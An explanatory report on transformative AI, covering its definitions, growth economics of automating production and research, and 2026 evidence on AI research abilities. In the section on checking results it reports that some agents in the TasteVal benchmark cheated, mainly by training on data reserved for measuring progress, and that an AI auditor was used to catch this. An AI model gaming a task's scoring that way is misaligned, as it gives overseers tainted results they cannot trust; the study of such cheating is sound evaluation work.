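# Transformative AI: whether machines could produce ideas and growth without human labour, and when

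## What transformative AI means and what makes economies grow

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the economy would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution, mainly by replacing human cognitive work. Interest in it centres on the possibility that machines could do the thinking that growth requires, including discovering new ideas, so that output would no longer depend on how many people work. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a few years and very fast growth to follow. Several growth economists accept that AI will become extremely capable but still expect growth to pick up only slowly, over decades.

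When the two camps give dates for transformative AI, they sometimes mean different events. Machines may acquire the necessary abilities in one year, take over research in a later year, and change how fast output grows later still. Definitions differ on which of these events counts as the arrival of transformative AI.

### Definitions by effect and by ability

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set the bar at the great turning points of economic history. Writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways:

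- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It can itself be the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

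Karnofsky pointed out that neither version strictly implies the other. For instance, an AI that could do half the world's paid work might change little if laws kept it out of most workplaces. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, possibly because they were used to hearing similar words in talk of a "fourth industrial revolution".

The word "transformative" also has a weaker use. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) start from change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try, and distinguish three levels by how broad and extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI would permanently alter one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI would alter most important parts of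 life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. Radically transformative AI would shift the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. This last level is what Karnofsky calls transformative AI. The difference matters for growth because an AI as important as electricity could change almost everything about daily life without raising the long-run growth rate, as electricity did in the United States.

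Economists tend to define transformative AI by what machines can do in place of workers. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2024) describes systems that can do all the cognitive work people can, including tasks that do not exist yet. Including future tasks rules out a common reply to worries about automation, that displaced workers will move into new kinds of jobs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) goes further and requires unaided machines to do every economically valuable task better than humans, including plumbing and nursing as well as research.

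A fourth definition concerns the structure of the economy. The theory of growth in industrial countries has long relied on two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957: output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, stays roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call AI transformative if it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. They argue that under almost any standard assumptions both regularities would then break, with growth accelerating sharply and the labour share falling. In a September 2025 revision, they found no sign of such a break in economic data.

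None of these is quite the same as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Trammell and Korinek define as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Korinek's definition comes closest. Karnofsky's is deliberately looser, because a system that excelled in a handful of sciences could meet it while lacking most human abilities. AGI is also a difficult yardstick because its competing definitions measure different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examined the claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checked the claim against competing definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological test profiles or on efficiency in learning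 new skills did not, and those based on economic substitution were inconclusive because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. One author did all the scoring, so the exact verdicts deserve some caution.

The same trouble arises with transformative AI. The table applies the main tests to four imaginary systems.

| Imaginary system | AGI, or Korinek's mastery of cognitive work | Karnofsky's detailed definition | Trammell and Korinek's test |
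|---|---|---|---|
| Does all the research in a few sciences and nothing else | Fails | Passes if a technology it develops drives a large enough transition | Fails until its discoveries lead to machines that replace labour |
| Does all cognitive work but controls no robots | Passes | Probably passes | Depends on how far scarce manual labour holds output back |
| Runs cheap robots that do most manual and routine work, and build more robots, but cannot do research | Fails | Passes if those tasks cover most of the jobs of 2016 | Passes if the remaining human tasks do not hold output back |
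| Gives states unprecedented powers of surveillance | Fails | Passes if the change is large enough | Fails |

A forecast that "transformative AI" will arrive by some year therefore means little until the forecaster says which test applies. AI could pass the tests based on ability well before it passes the one based on growth and the labour share. How long any gap lasts depends on what makes economies grow.

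### Capital, labour and productivity

Economists usually describe output as coming from two inputs: capital, which includes machines, buildings, software and other equipment, and labour, which is the work people do. Doubling both should roughly double output, since a second set of workers with a second set of equipment can do what the first set did. If only capital increases, each addition raises output by less, just as an office gains a great deal from the first computer on each desk but very little from the fifth.

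How quickly the gains fade depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier guide for readers outside economics, uses left and right shoes as an extreme example. However cheap left shoes become, nobody wants more than one for each right shoe, so σ is zero. Handmade and factory-made goods have a high σ because one can usually replace the other.

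Who earns what depends on whether σ is above or below one. When σ is below one, an input that becomes plentiful takes a smaller share of spending, because its price falls proportionally faster than its quantity rises. People spent a much larger part of their income on food, for example, when it was scarce. When σ is above one, the plentiful input takes a growing share, as factory goods did after the Industrial Revolution.

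Trammell and Korinek put σ for capital and labour today at one or lower, which means a shortage of workers limits how much extra machines can add to output. If σ is below one, accumulating capital with a fixed workforce would eventually stop growth and push capital's share of income towards zero. But output per person has kept rising, and capital's share in rich countries has long stayed near a third.

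Technology has kept it rising by making each hour of work produce more. If every worker becomes 2% more productive each year, the economy behaves as though its workforce were growing by 2%. Investment can then keep pace with this growing "effective" workforce, and both of Kaldor's regularities follow. Economists measure technology's contribution indirectly, as total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in capital and labour. Because it is a remainder, it also includes gains that have little to do with invention, such as those from workers moving from badly run firms to better ones.

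### Ideas, and the people who find them

Technology consists of ideas, and Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize for working out how ideas differ from other goods. The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *AI and Economic Growth*, explains the difference using an apple. Only one person can eat the apple, but billions of people can benefit from a vaccine design at the same time. A country needs a million computers to make a million workers more productive with computers, but one new idea can make all of them more productive at once. Income per person therefore depends on the *total* stock of ideas, but on the amount of capital *per worker*.

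Jones next argues that because ideas come from people, more people searching means more ideas, and more ideas mean higher income for everyone. Income per person can therefore keep growing in the long run only if the number of people looking for ideas keeps growing too. Jones admits that this conclusion is less intuitive than the steps that lead to it.

The historical record gives it a good deal of support. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the spread of electricity, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, and none of these moved it off that path for long. Research effort, meanwhile, has soared. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

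growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing American spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers that the money could have hired. They measured growth as growth in total factor productivity, averaged by decade. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, because 23 times as many researchers produced no faster growth. Growth also slowed, which accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

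Bloom and colleagues also measured research productivity for individual products, because such totals can mislead. If the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, each product can get the same attention and improve at the same rate as before, even though research productivity falls in the aggregate figures. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen for crop yields, in medical research and at most of the firms they studied, though at widely different rates. The case studies might be unrepresentative, and the data on firms are rougher, but both show a decline.

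Growth theorists capture all this in an idea production function, the equation that links research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas. In a common version, with *A* for the level of technology and *L* for the number of researchers,

growth rate of *A* = constant × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent β represents diminishing returns to research, the tendency of each advance to need more effort than the last. The exponent λ reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the ideas they produce in a year, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

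Growth holds steady when the top of the fraction rises as fast as the bottom, which happens when technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite a value of about one third for λ/β, from the later published version of the study by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, research effort growing at 4.3% a year sustains productivity growth of roughly 1.4%. A single, permanent doubling of the number of researchers would speed up growth for a while, but growth would return to its old rate as the easier discoveries ran out, leaving technology about 26% more advanced than it would have been without the doubling. If the number of researchers stopped growing, growth would fall towards zero.

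On this account, the 2% growth path has depended on continually expanding the research workforce. Part of that expansion came from a rising share of the population going into research, which cannot continue forever. Eventually the research workforce can grow only as fast as the population, and population growth is slowing.

Some growth economists reject this account. In their fully endogenous models, a fixed population can sustain constant growth, so something other than a shortage of researchers must explain why growth did not take off as research effort multiplied. One possible explanation is that research has to proceed in sequence. If each experiment must wait for the results of the one before, extra staff make little difference. Another is that an innovation earns money only until a better one displaces it, so firms would cut back on research if innovations came much faster. The aggregate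 data do not show which account is right, because Bloom and colleagues could estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which is consistent with both numbers being large or both being close to zero. The answer matters for AI because millions of machine researchers would relieve a shortage of researchers but would do little to speed up experiments that must be run in sequence.

### Two routes to growth without more workers

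In Korinek's account, land was the scarce input before industrialisation, and the food supply limited population growth. In the industrial age, technology advanced and people could build as much capital as they could save for, so labour became the bottleneck, which made it valuable. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since then. If machines could do what people do, an economy could produce labour as it does capital, and labour would no longer be the bottleneck.

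The claim that growth could "decouple" from the human workforce is best taken to mean that output could keep growing, without fading, even if the number of human workers and researchers did not grow. Growth would not have to be fast. An economy that grew at 2% a year for ever with a constant population would have decoupled, which on Jones's account today's economies cannot do. People would not have to stop working either. Machines could bring about decoupling by replacing labour in making goods, ideas or both.

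**Making goods.** Ordinarily an extra machine adds less than the last because there is nobody new to operate it. A machine that fully replaces a worker brings its own operator, and the diminishing returns disappear. In the simplest case, where machines and people are perfect substitutes,

output = *m* × capital + *b* × workers

where *m* is the yearly output of a unit of capital and *b* that of a worker. Suppose that each unit of capital turns out half its own value every year and that the economy reinvests a fifth of its output. Leaving wear and tear aside, the capital stock then grows by about 10% a year once machines do most of the work, and it goes on doing so with no new workers and no new ideas. The human contribution stays where it was while the total grows around it, so the labour share heads for zero. If better technology also raises *m* from year to year, the growth rate itself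 keeps climbing. This is the case that Trammell and Korinek regard as robust: sufficiently complete automation of production speeds up growth in nearly every model they review, though natural resources could hold it back to some degree.

**Making ideas.** In this case people still make the goods, but machines do the research. Since everyone can use a new idea at once, a fixed workforce can keep becoming more productive as the machines find more ideas. Output pays for machines, the machines find ideas, and the ideas raise output. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. If capital replaces human researchers in the idea production function and grows in line with output, growth continues without population growth only if λ is at least as large as β. The economy-wide ratio of λ to β is one third, well below the required one. Trammell and Korinek calculate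 that, at that ratio, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, after what might be a considerable burst of growth while much more computing power went into research. Separate estimates of the ratio for chips and software are much higher. The labour share would probably stay well above zero, since production would still need people.

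The two kinds of automation would also reinforce each other. Machine researchers could invent robots to replace labour in factories and hospitals, and automated factories could build the chips needed to run more machine researchers. Much of the disagreement about transformative AI is over which kind comes first and how soon the other follows. Software could do research without robots, at least where the experiments run on computers, but making most goods still takes physical work.

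### Growth rates in figures

Small differences in yearly growth compound into very large differences in the size of an economy. The average yearly growth rate over n years is the nth root of the total growth multiple, minus one. An economy that doubles in 15 years therefore grows by an average of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7%, a year.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
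| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |

"Explosive growth" usually means that output grows by roughly 30% or more a year, about ten times the modern norm. Some papers instead use it for growth whose *rate* keeps rising, however slowly, which Trammell and Korinek call a growth explosion. "Superexponential growth" is a clearer name for this. If an economy's growth rate rose a little every year, from 2% to 3% over a century, its growth would be superexponential, though few people living in it would notice. Steady growth of 30% a year would only be exponential, even though it would multiply output more than fiftyfold within 15 years.

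## The abilities AI would need to produce ideas and do non-routine work

Both routes to growth without more workers require machines to do work that economists long expected to stay with people. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classed tasks as routine if they follow rules that a programmer could write down. Computers took over many routine tasks from the 1970s on because they could be programmed with those rules. Non-routine tasks require judgement that people cannot fully explain.

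| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing people |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning, truck driving |

Non-routine cognitive work seemed safe from automation because programmers had to specify every step a computer took, and no scientist can specify every step in recognising a promising hypothesis. Computers made such work more valuable, because scientists benefited from the same cheap calculation that replaced clerks.

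Machine learning removed the need to spell out the steps of a task. Today's models learn first from huge amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring answers. Automation therefore now depends less on whether anyone can state the rule for a task than on whether the answers can be checked quickly and easily. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can do the scoring, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

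Research contains steps that differ a great deal in this respect:

1. choosing a question
2. forming a hypothesis, or an idea of how to attack the problem
3. designing a test
4. carrying out the work, over days or months
5. checking the result
6. judging what the result is worth

By late 2026, AI could match or beat experts at the middle steps in several fields where the work happens on a computer, but it was weakest at the first and last steps.

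### Solving problems that people have posed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps without supervision.

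*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. Only about a fifth of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by brute search; most are general proofs. The paper puts the computing cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a total of roughly $2,000 for ten earlier results.

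These results cover the second and fourth steps and are the clearest evidence that AI can produce new ideas. They do not cover the first step, because open problems are ones that mathematicians have already chosen, stated precisely and agreed are worth solving.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI. Each has a numerical answer that nobody could guess, and the AI agents got no hints. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 per problem, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access both solved 46, so they must have absorbed much of the research literature in training. The best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, solved 27.

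Each agent had only one run at the full set, so small differences mean little. A larger limitation is that the set consists of what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result with known techniques. They advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. Before reaching such a problem, a physicist has to construct a theory, find a good question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. Agents had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by the time of the study. The researchers also judged, from their own experience and conversations rather than measurement, that agents were poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is just as interesting, as physicists commonly do.

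### Designing experiments

Experimenters with limited equipment need research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), from P-Zero Research, tested this skill with eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so the tested model's coding skill could not affect its score.

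Twenty-four human experts worked under the same arrangement, with at least two on each task, and the best attempt at each task set the standard. Everyone had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much of that time a researcher saved. If a model needs 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score, its multiplier is 2.

The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Multipliers at the frontier had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before then.

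Judged by the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, models improved at a steady pace, doubling relative to the experts every 14.6 months. Their speed at reaching a good result improved much faster than the quality of their results. The tasks also suit machines because scoring usually takes under ten minutes and contains little noise, and no experiment needs more than one chip.

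A political science study suggests that models' skill at designing research extends beyond the field of AI. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, 15 times each. Graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading scholar of the subject, without knowing who or what had produced each one. GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost every new frontier model came out ahead of him, because the models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history separates otherwise similar groups. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the graders could judge only the plans.

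### Working for longer

Real projects require many such decisions in a row. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures how well AI sustains such work by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, rates each task by how long skilled people take to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people 12 hours, though the model may finish them in far less time.

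According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. It was about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the second figure literally. Its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often estimated how long those would take people instead of timing people doing them.

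A steady doubling of AI's time horizon need not mean a steady gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

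In November 2026, METR published results from a revised version of the test with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In one new task, models had to design tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, but the researchers found none of them useful.

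TasteVal gives some indication of whether models keep making progress over a long run. GPT-5, from 2025, still improved its solution in the last ten of the 40 chip-hours in only 21% of runs, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Older models tended to settle on their first workable solution and then adjust its settings.

Small error rates also compound over long projects. The headline time horizon uses a success rate of 50%, which few employers would accept. Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 100 dependent steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Long projects can still succeed if somebody notices the mistakes.

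### Checking results

In mathematics, a computer can detect errors. Lean is a programming language in which a proof is written as code, and the software accepts the code only if every step follows from the last. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement, which may be a few lines long, matches the original problem. Without a formal proof, errors can spread. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one of them, on which the other two depended, contained a sign error. Another 14 needed repairs, which is normal for difficult mathematics.

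AI has also become good enough to reveal errors in the solutions used to grade it. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's physics answers wrong, then found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts fixed these errors, Astra's answers proved correct. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), expert re-grading also exposed broken evaluations, and models scored close to the maximum on leading tests.

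A correct number can come from a bad argument, so *PHYRD* (2026) sets 63 problems on deriving published results in theoretical physics and 43 on what happens when the assumptions change. The remaining failures on these problems include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

Models are less careful with noisy data than the strongest human experts. In the TasteVal transcripts, those experts first reran the same experiment to measure how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to test several changes at once, which makes it harder to tell which of them worked.

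Agents also sometimes cheat, getting a good score in a way that the task forbids. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every TasteVal run for cheating, then reviewed each flagged submission by hand and discarded those that had cheated. The most common violation, found in 33% of the invalid submissions, was training on data meant only for measuring progress.

The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn partly attribute this to their careful prompt wording and task design, so agents may cheat more under other conditions. Even if agents cheated in only 1% of projects, a company that ran 10,000 projects would get about 100 tainted results, and it would have to check all 10,000 unless it could tell which ones were tainted.

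### Choosing questions and judging results

Choosing a question and judging a result both require a sense of what is worth knowing, and AI does worse at this. The AI proposals that graders rated above James Snyder's work for study design mostly scored below it on the other criterion, how much the study would teach about an important question. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in physics, where the agents they asked for new problems focused on details a physicist might find dull.

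In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare pairs of AI safety research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would score 77%.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models' research ideas without using graders. They showed six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short on concrete approaches. However, the test rewards predicting what people will do, so a brilliant idea that every human researcher overlooked would count as a miss.

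That difficulty affects all such tests, because people disagree about what makes research good. The human graders in the political science study did not consistently agree on the quality of questions. Hall and Myers wonder whether quality in such a field is a stable property, or whether people value the work partly because a person produced it. In the AI safety study, the researchers' first judgements predicted a colleague's choice only 53% of the time. The rate rose to 68% after pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident.

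Low scores for taste could therefore mean that AI lacks an ability good researchers have, or that there is little for the tests to measure. The AI safety result supports the first explanation, because experienced researchers agree with one another more than the models agree with them. The political science result is consistent with both. The effect on growth depends on whether the chosen questions turn out to be fruitful, and none of these studies followed a question long enough to find out.

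### Fields where checking is slow

AI benefits in two ways when answers are easy to check. During training, the checks provide the scores a model learns from. Afterwards, people can run the model on thousands of problems and keep only the answers that pass. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten, but this hardly matters when an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and software can check the proof. A similar failure rate would matter much more to a laboratory that had to test eleven compounds on patients for each one that worked. Easy checking also affects the evidence about what AI can do, because researchers can most easily measure AI on tasks that a computer can grade.

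Jaffe and Sherburn tested the point directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks, so models had to work out for themselves what progress looked like, as researchers usually do. The multiplier of one strong model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older, weaker model fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the human experts whose results set the standard had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that a good part of what AI achieves depends on having a clear score. It doesn't show that AI is improving more slowly on messier tasks.

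Better software alone cannot solve the problem of slow feedback in biology and medicine. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Biomedical AI systems already generate hypotheses and propose experiments, and laboratories have confirmed several of their findings. But the feedback arrives late and in small amounts, which makes it hard to learn from. A trial that follows patients for two years takes at least that long, however quickly a machine designs it, and an ecologist studying how a forest recovers from fire has to wait for it to recover.

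If AI could predict results well enough, scientists would need fewer tests. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own study. The best models closed about half the gap between a simple baseline, which guesses that the next score will equal the last one, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. However, these were computer experiments on familiar kinds of problem, and cells and patients are less predictable.

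Much non-routine work outside research resembles medicine more than mathematics, because its results are slow to appear and hard to judge. A manager may need a year to learn whether a new hire or a reorganisation was a good decision, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. Studies of research provide little evidence of how well AI would do such work.

### Inventing by combining ideas

Some people doubt that a system trained on existing text can produce anything really new. One answer is that most inventions combine things that already existed. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this idea in 1998, comparing ideas to plants that breeders cross to produce new varieties. Thomas Edison, for example, developed domestic electric lighting by combining his light bulb with the existing idea of a gas distribution network.

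The number of possible pairs of ideas grows faster than the number of ideas. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 ideas give 499,500 pairs and 2,000 ideas give nearly two million. Each successful combination adds a new idea to the stock, which can then be paired with the others. Weitzman concluded that people would never run short of combinations, and that growth would eventually be limited by their ability to work out which were useful. A machine that has read the literature of every field could add to that ability, especially for pairs of ideas so far apart that no one person knows both.

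AI's recent results look much like this. Leech and colleagues discuss a 199-page proof from the October release about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. None contained a component unknown to the literature, and the better submissions mostly combined published components. None of the human experts' submissions was a true invention either. Of these, 72% combined published components, 20% followed a known recipe, and 8% altered a known component. Combining known methods may be the best way to work when the limit is 40 hours on one chip.

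Whether companies would use AI to attempt bolder combinations is a separate matter, because boldness has to pay. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations fail more often, but bring larger advances and larger profits when they succeed. AI does a share α of the tasks in research and people do the rest:

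research effort = (AI input ÷ α)^α × (researchers ÷ (1 − α))^(1 − α)

AI raises the chance of success for ideas at every distance, and proportionally more for distant ones. This encourages firms to be ambitious. But rivals have AI too and displace each innovation sooner, which reduces the reward for taking a large risk.

Under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger while AI does a small share of the work, and the second is stronger once the share is large. As AI's share grows, firms therefore choose more ambitious projects at first and small improvements later. Knowledge can still grow faster because small advances come more often, but growth slows if ambition falls quickly enough. Firms may also choose less ambitious projects than would be best for society, since later innovators benefit from a large advance without paying for it.

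The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one between research tasks, so more AI always raises research effort. With α at one half, for example, doubling AI input raises effort by 41%. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another than that, those done by humans would limit research effort more. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by the economist Joshua Gans with the opposite order, in which limited AI draws scientists towards safe questions and only highly capable AI makes bold ones attractive.

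The data are also mixed. In one study that Bazzichi and colleagues review, which covers natural science papers from 1980 to 2025, scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. The comparison may partly reflect which scientists adopt AI. Another study looked at the effects of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and found that basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown. AI may narrow research where it works best on well-studied subjects, and widen it where it supplies information whose absence had kept researchers away.

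### Ideas that raise output

An idea adds to growth only if it lets an economy make more or better things from the same labour and capital. In the idea production function, *A* measures the productivity that new ideas bring, so a theorem and a cheaper battery do not count equally. The number of problems AI solves is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to productivity. Leech and colleagues call the zeta function result unprecedented if true, but list its practical value as "none". It guarantees the answers of certain algorithms, but existing versions of those algorithms are already fast. The result may still become useful, as pure mathematics sometimes has decades later.

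In industry, too, novel ideas are not always economically valuable. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research on patents in which those that opened new topics tended to come from searching familiar areas of knowledge, while economic value was associated with novelty and with combining a wider range of knowledge. In drug research, AI has helped most with moderately novel drugs, and at firms with enough expertise to discard its false leads. Even a good lead has to go through trials, approval and manufacture before it raises output.

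A modest idea can become useful much sooner. A better recipe for training AI models, the kind of result TasteVal requires, may contain nothing a specialist would call original. But a computer can test it within hours, and it immediately lowers a cost that AI companies already pay.

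## The view that machines could replace labour throughout production

Replacing labour in production is one of two routes to growth without more workers, and the only one of the two that needs no new ideas. How much it would speed up growth depends mainly on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

### How fast machines can reproduce themselves

Suppose an economy invests a share *s* of its output each year and loses a share *d* of its capital to wear and obsolescence. Then

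growth rate of capital = *s* × (output ÷ capital) − *d*

Trammell and Korinek put American output at $29 trillion a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, value the country's capital stock at $70 trillion. Each dollar of capital therefore yields about 41 cents of output a year. If the share of output invested (*s*) is 20% and capital depreciates at 5% a year (*d*), the capital stock grows by 3.3% a year.

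That growth cannot last if labour is essential. Since capital earns about a third of income, doubling it with the same workers and technology would raise output by only about 26%. Each dollar of capital would then produce 26 cents of output a year, and capital would grow by 0.2% a year.

If machines did every task, the yearly output of a unit of capital, *m*, would not fall as capital grew, and so

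growth rate of output = *s* × *m* − *d*

Trammell and Korinek interpret *m* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. These made-up cases show how much its size matters.

| Output per unit of capital (*m*) | Share invested (*s*) | Yearly loss of capital (*d*) | Growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41, as today | 20% | 5% | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15% | 5 years |
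| 2 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 7 years |

In the first case, growth hardly rises, although it no longer needs new workers or ideas. In the third, growth is explosive. The fourth has the same productive machines, but they become obsolete quickly, as computer chips do, so most investment goes to replacing them.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the cost of a machine worker, starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, the AI hardware needed to match that, plus the electricity to run it, cost about $15,000. If AI software used computing power as efficiently as the brain, an economy that invested 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year without technological progress. If capital lost 30% of its value each year, the same growth would require the economy to invest 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries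 have done.

A higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^16 operations a second, raises the cost to $150,000, which lowers growth in the same model to about 6% a year before subtracting wear and tear. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) cites estimates as high as 10^18. The price of hardware has been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would take roughly eight years to make up for a tenfold difference and 25 years for a thousandfold difference.

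The prices of actual AI work are probably a better guide than comparisons with the brain. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, AI did about a day's expert work for under $3, so a year of such work would cost less than $1,000. However, the problems were unusually well defined, and none required a robot.

### Why automating production matters more than automating research

Trammell and Korinek are more confident about automating production than about automating research alone because copies of machines are more useful in a factory than in a laboratory. A second factory with the same machines makes as many goods as the first, but a second laboratory with the same machine researchers may repeat the first one's discoveries. Also, as long as making goods takes people, the output that pays for machine researchers grows only as fast as their discoveries raise human productivity.

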